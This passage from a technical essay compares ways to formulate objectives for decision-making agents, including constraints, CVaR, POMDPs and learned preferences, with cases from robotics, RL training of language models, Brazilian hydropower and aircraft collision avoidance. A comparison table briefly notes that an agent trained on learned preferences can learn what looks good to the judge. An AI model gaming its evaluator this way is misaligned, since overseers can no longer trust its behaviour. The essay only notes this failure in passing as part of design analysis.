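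Even then, a designer may find the best policy by solving a family of reward problems. Take the earlier example of an agent that adds 0 or 1 to the result of a coin toss and scores its mean total minus 3 times the variance. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in a case like this to the fifth axiom and recommend augmentation. But variance also violates independence, since mixing two certain totals creates variance where there was none. What works is to rewrite the score of a policy with total $G$ as

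$$\mathbb{E}[G] - 3\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_m \mathbb{E}\big[G - 3(G-m)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $m$, this is an expected utility, which an agent that remembers the coin can maximise. At $m = 1$, totals of 0, 1 and 2 are worth $-3$, 1 and $-1$, so the agent always brings its total to 1, which is the best policy. The same kind of search works for CVaR. The search doesn't produce one reward that ranks every policy correctly, because the right value of $m$ differs between policies.

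### Asking only for the right best policy

The negative results would matter less if a reward only had to make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" in that case, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. But the designer has to know the best policy already to write that reward, and the reward may still rank the other policies wrongly.

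This reply also fails when the only optimal policy is random, as it is for the robot with a limit on lateness. Under a fixed reward, that policy can at best tie with other policies.

### Are the offending preferences irrational?

The remaining reply is that preferences that violate the axioms are mistakes, which a designer should correct before writing an objective. The case for independence is quite strong. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it replaced both options with C, the choice makes no difference, and if it didn't, the choice is between A and B. An agent that ignores this reasoning can go wrong like the robot that tosses a coin for the bridge and then refuses to cross because its chance of being late is now 10%. Bowling and colleagues also note that the human irrationality psychologists have documented at length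 is not in itself a counterexample, because people can have rational goals and pursue them badly.

A designer who accepts this reply has to replace every limit with a penalty, such as 12 steps for a late parcel. That may be hard to justify if a contract or a regulator sets the limit and nobody knows how large the penalty should be.

Sometimes the designer can keep the limit and satisfy the axioms by changing what counts as one outcome. A customer who accepts 5% late deliveries probably cares about the record over many trips. Suppose the contract covers 100 deliveries and allows at most 5 late ones. The robot can count its late deliveries, take the bridge until there have been 5, and then switch to the road. If blockages are independent, it uses the bridge for 49.7 deliveries on average and needs an average of 4.40 steps per delivery, practically the same as if it tossed a coin each time.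 It always keeps the contract without tossing a coin, while a robot that tosses coins will sometimes be late more than 5 times. A Markov reward can express this objective if the state includes the count, for example with a reward of −1 per step and a very large penalty for the sixth late delivery.

Abel and Ho (2026) are more neutral. They regard the axioms as choices about how a goal should relate to behaviour, and encourage researchers to explore other sets of axioms. They also think a notation for goals must be judged by the computation it allows. Markov rewards remain attractive by that standard because the Bellman equation applies to them, even though several other notations can express more.

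Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that two of the axioms fail for living things. They accept the theorem and concede that having many drives is no obstacle, because a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can record whatever changes their weights. They reject completeness on the grounds that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, which nobody can rank on a single scale. This seems to show only that an outside observer can't rank species. It doesn't follow that a grasshopper, or the designer of a robot, can't compare two outcomes.

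They argue against independence on the grounds that bodily needs have lethal limits, so an animal has to satisfy them instead of maximising anything. They model this as a constrained MDP, in which an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit, and then apply the example with L and R. But that example depends on a limit on *expected* totals, and an animal starves when its reserves run out, whatever the average over its possible lives. A limit that applies to every trajectory doesn't require random choices, and if the state includes the animal's reserves, a reward of 1 for each day it stays alive expresses the goal of survival.

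## Which formulation suits which problem?

A more expressive objective is usually harder to optimise, so a designer should look for the simplest one that ranks the important policies correctly. Five questions narrow the choice, and it helps to ask them in this order.

1. *Does the task end, and can the agent always complete it?* If the answer to both is yes, the natural objective is the expected cost to the goal, without a discount that could make a gamble look better than it is. If every policy may fail, the designer must also put a price on failure, limit its probability or rank success above cost. If the task never ends, average reward suits steady operation, and discounting suits tasks in which early rewards really do count for more.

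2. *Is any cost non-negotiable?* If someone can say how much of one cost is worth a unit of another, a weighted sum is enough. If they can only name a limit, the problem is a constrained one, and they must decide whether the limit applies to an average, to a probability or to every trip. A limit on every trip rules out any action that might break it. Lee warns that training a policy does not guarantee that every action is safe, so a robot still needs actuator limits and an independent safety monitor.

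3. *Does the spread of outcomes matter?* A courier with a thousand parcels a day can work with the average, because quick trips make up for slow ones. A hospital waiting for one delivery of blood may not be able to, and would need a risk measure.

4. *Does the agent see the state?* If it lacks only a fact about its own past, such as the time already spent, the designer can add that to the state. If something else is hidden and the agent can do nothing to find out more, an average over the possibilities is often enough. The original delivery is such a case, which is why the blocked bridge could be treated as plain chance. Planning with beliefs is worth the trouble when observations arrive along the way and can change what the agent should do.

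5. *Can anyone write the reward down?* If a program can check the result, the program can supply the reward. If people know which outcomes matter but not how much, the designer can ask them about trade-offs. Comparisons of behaviour are for tasks where people only recognise a good result when they see it. They supply the numbers, but the designer still has to answer the other four questions.

The formulations can be combined because each changes a different part of the problem, and using one can make another unnecessary. For example, when the delivery robot has both its camera and the 5% limit on late deliveries, it can check first. Even its slowest trip then takes only 6 steps, so it is never late and has no reason to toss a coin. It averages 3.3 steps, compared with 4.4 under the limit without a camera.

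The table considers each formulation separately. The choices in the last column assume the original 20-step blockage, a 5% limit on lateness, CVaR over the worst 10% of trips and a perfect camera.

| Formulation | Input it needs | Best policy | Solution method | Typical failure | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Rewards and a discount factor | Deterministic, depends on the state | Value iteration, Q-learning, policy gradients | Distant outcomes count for too little | Bridge |
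| Cost to a goal | Step costs and a reachable goal | Deterministic and proper | Value iteration, optimistic learning | Free loops, or infinite cost when every route may fail | Bridge |
| Limits on costs | A reward, separate costs and their limits | Often random, in at most one state per limit | Linear program, Lagrange multipliers | Training oscillates, or single trips break a limit that holds on average | Half-and-half |
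| Risk measure | A measure and a risk level | For static CVaR, deterministic with a running total | Bellman equation on the enlarged state, search over thresholds | Excessive caution, or plans that change halfway | Road |
| Hidden state | A model of the observations and an initial belief | Depends on the belief | Point-based planning, tree search, networks with memory | Too much computation, or a wrong model | Check first |
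| Learned preferences | Comparisons and a model of how people choose | Deterministic for a plain learned reward, random with a KL penalty | Fit a reward and then train, or DPO | The agent learns what looks good to the judge | Depends on how the preferences are used |

In the last row, the robot takes the bridge if it learns the cost of a step and minimises that cost. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and an even reference policy, it takes the bridge only 77% of the time.

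### A robot and a language model that must finish

Zhang and Ornik (2026), in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations*, steer a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, to a target in an area 16 metres square. The quadrotor gets no position measurements in parts of the area, and the planner doesn't know exactly how it responds to commands. The task ends at the target, and they assume that some policy always reaches it, so they minimise the undiscounted expected cost of getting there. They divide the area into tiles. For a tile without position measurements, the cost of leaving as intended is the estimated time the move takes, and the cost of leaving through the wrong side is $\lambda$ times the distance to the nearest tile with measurements.

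The aircraft receives no observations in the blind tiles, so Zhang and Ornik fix its commands before it enters and turn the possible errors into transition probabilities. The planner therefore does not need a belief over the aircraft's hidden position. With $\lambda = 1$ the aircraft flew through the blind region and took about 361 seconds, and with $\lambda = 300$ it flew around the region and took about 411 seconds. Treating blind tiles as obstacles would have ruled out the quicker route.

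These are single simulated flights, so they don't show how often the aircraft would get lost. In the cost formula, the penalty replaces the travel time instead of adding to it, so, oddly, a move that strays into a tile with measurements has zero cost. A designer who doesn't know what $\lambda$ should be could instead limit the probability of leaving a blind tile on the wrong side.

Language models that solve mathematics problems also have to finish, but they can't always find the right answer. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formulates the task as an MDP in which the model earns the usual reward of 1 only if it reaches the right answer within its token budget. The state is the text so far, which the model sees in full, and a program checks the answer to determine the reward.

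The step budget is part of the objective. If the delivery robot earned a reward of 1 for arriving within 10 steps, it would take the road, which always gets it there in time. With a budget of 4 steps, it would take the bridge, because the road would always take too long.

Ayoub and colleagues shortened a model's answers by discounting only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1%, because the model sometimes left out tags that the checking program required or dropped zeros from long numbers.

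A small penalty per token and a discount treat failed attempts differently, though they are sometimes regarded as equivalent. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens, the model has a 20% chance of solving it, and success earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the attempt scores $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ on average, so the model does better to give up at once. A discount reduces the reward for success but never makes trying worse than giving up.

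No program can check the answer in open-ended conversation, so the reward comes from a model fitted to people's preferences. When the right answer to a mathematics problem is known, a program can check it, and a learned reward would add the reward model's errors for no benefit. But a program that checks only the final answer also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes both kinds of training as the same maximisation with different sources of reward.

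### Transmission budgets and dry years

In Sun and Pappas (2026), *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, a scheduler decides which of several sensors may transmit in each time slot. A controller acts on the latest reports, and some errors are more serious than others; for instance, mistaking a dangerous state for a safe one can be much worse than the reverse. The system runs forever, so Sun and Pappas minimise the average cost per slot. Bandwidth and energy are given as budgets, so Sun and Pappas limit how often the sensors transmit instead of adding a penalty for each transmission.

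Their example has three sources of information and two sensors. One sensor may transmit in at most 35% of slots, the other in at most 30%, and the two together in at most 50%. As the penalty for each transmission rises, the best deterministic policy's transmission rate falls in jumps, and one of these jumps skips over the 50% limit. So, as with the delivery robot's limit on lateness, a fixed penalty is not enough, and the best policy has to randomise.

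The scheduler can randomise once, at the start, by drawing one deterministic policy and keeping it, but if it draws a busier policy, the network will exceed its budget for as long as it runs. If the budget protects a battery, the scheduler should alternate between the policies instead.

The model also assumes that the scheduler always observes the true state of every source through a separate local connection. If the scheduler learned the states only from the transmissions, it would need a belief about each source's state, and a transmission would help by informing the scheduler as well as by correcting the controller.

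Brazil's electricity system has a different problem with scarce resources. Its operators must decide how much water to use now and how much to keep in the reservoirs. As the documentation of Cobre, a program for such problems, explains, a run of dry years can empty the reservoirs and force the system to rely on expensive thermal power. A low average cost is little comfort in such years, so since 2013 the official models have minimised a mixture,

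$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C),$$

where $C$ is the future cost. The current setting is written (15,40), which Abraceel's *Alterações dos modelos computacionais para 2025* (2024) spells out as $\alpha = 15\%$ and $\lambda = 40\%$. The worst 15% of outcomes thus get an extra weight of 40%.

The robot's choice of route depends on the setting. According to CT PMO/PLD (2026), the technical committee responsible for the models, the setting in 2013 was (50,25). For the delivery, that setting gives the bridge a score of $0.75 \times 3.8 + 0.25 \times 5.6 = 4.25$, which is better than the road's 5. Under (15,40) the bridge scores 7.88, so the robot takes the road.

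The same settings can also produce different levels of risk aversion in different models. In 2025 Brazil adopted a model that represents its reservoirs in more detail, though planners still use the old one for decisions about new power plants. Miguel (2025) reports that the previous setting, (25,35), would have made the new model too tolerant of risk. *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*, from Brazil's energy ministry (MME), describes (15,40) in the new model as equivalent to (25,35) in the old one.

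In June 2026 the government's electricity monitoring committee kept the (15,40) setting for 2027. Of the 45 valid responses to a public consultation, 11 had supported that setting and 29 had asked for (15,30). Critics argued that so much caution keeps electricity expensive. One estimate in the consultation put Brazilian inflation in 2025 at 4.26% under the existing setting and 4.15% under (15,30). Supporters wanted stable rules for investors and a safety margin against drought.

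The monitoring committee's reasons, as MME reports them, suggest testing an objective by whether officials have to override the models that use it. If the models are less cautious than the people who run the system, officials have to order thermal plants to run outside the models' schedule, and prices no longer reflect what electricity costs. These interventions have become less necessary with more cautious settings. The models also use minimum reservoir levels of 20% to 30% of capacity, depending on the region. CT PMO/PLD distinguishes these physical safeguards from CVaR, which deals with economic risk.

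### Ore of unknown quality

A flotation cell uses air bubbles to separate a valuable mineral from ground rock. Its operators choose how long to run each batch and how much air to pump in, without knowing exactly what is in the ore or how the cell will respond. *AI-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty for Mineral Processing Operations* (Xu, Eskanlou and colleagues, 2025) models a simplified phosphate cell as a POMDP. The reward is a rough estimate of the product's value minus operating costs, and the agent can measure the ore before choosing the cell's settings.

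They compared the POMDP planner with two standard methods over 100 simulated batches, equivalent to a year's work. A PID controller keeps the output close to fixed targets for purity and for the share of mineral recovered. Model predictive control maximises the same reward as the POMDP planner, but relies on a fixed model of the cell. When that model was accurate, model predictive control earned 119 million dollars a year more than the PID controller and the POMDP planner 95 million more. When the model was poor, the figures were 126 and 283 million. (All are medians of 100 simulations.)

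In this comparison, replacing fixed targets with a reward for profit helped both planners, which accepted a lower recovery in return for a purer product. Planning for what the agent might learn helped only when there was something important to learn. Model predictive control that updated its model from the same data, but didn't choose actions in order to learn, did little better than the version with a fixed model.

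With a poor model, the POMDP planner overtook model predictive control after 3 measurements of the ore. With a moderately accurate model it needed 30, and with an accurate one it never did. The published reward includes no charge for taking a measurement, so the tests don't show how well the planner would judge whether one is worth paying for. Xu and colleagues invented the cell's behaviour for the demonstration, so the dollar figures are not a forecast for a real plant.

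### Aircraft that must not collide

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, draws on several formulations. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS issued more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and that even small changes to its rules had effects that were hard to predict. The designers of ACAS X instead wrote an objective with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for telling a pilot to climb or descend, for strengthening that instruction and for reversing it.

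An encounter between aircraft lasts about a minute, so the problem needs no discount. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment when they would meet and stores the value of every instruction in a table. The state includes the previous instruction because a Markov reward could not otherwise penalize a reversal.

The smaller penalties, such as the one for alerting, affect when the system gives instructions. In a simplified example, if neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision, the best action is to give no instruction, since an alert would add a penalty without preventing the collision. When two aircraft in level flight are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait until it becomes clear which will be higher. If the objective counted only collisions, the system would have no reason to avoid needless alerts, which can make pilots distrust it.

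The sensors are imprecise, so ACAS X calculates a belief and averages the values in the table over it. This shortcut, called QMDP, takes little computation in flight, but it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. A delivery robot that used it would calculate the same 3.3 expected steps for standing still for one step as for raising its camera, so it might wait at the depot forever. The flaw should matter less for aircraft, because their sensors keep measuring no matter what the pilot does.

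The developers spent 15 months settling the costs, alternating between simulated encounters and adjustments to the system. In effect, they were searching for costs that would make the rates of near-collisions and unnecessary alerts both acceptable. A constrained formulation would have computed those costs from explicit limits. Katz and colleagues also describe methods that use the stated preferences of regulators, manufacturers and pilots to infer the balance they want.

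Some requirements were hard to include in the original MDP, so ACAS X adds costs when it consults the table. One discourages instructions to descend near the ground. Another is large enough to rule out a climb when the other aircraft has sent the message "Do Not Climb".

If several aircraft approach at once, the system rates each instruction by its expected value against the most threatening aircraft and picks the instruction with the best rating. This does not always minimise the total risk. Suppose one instruction carries a 1% risk of collision with each of two aircraft, and another carries a 1.2% risk with one and none with the other. If only collisions counted, the system would choose the first, although its total risk is about 2%.
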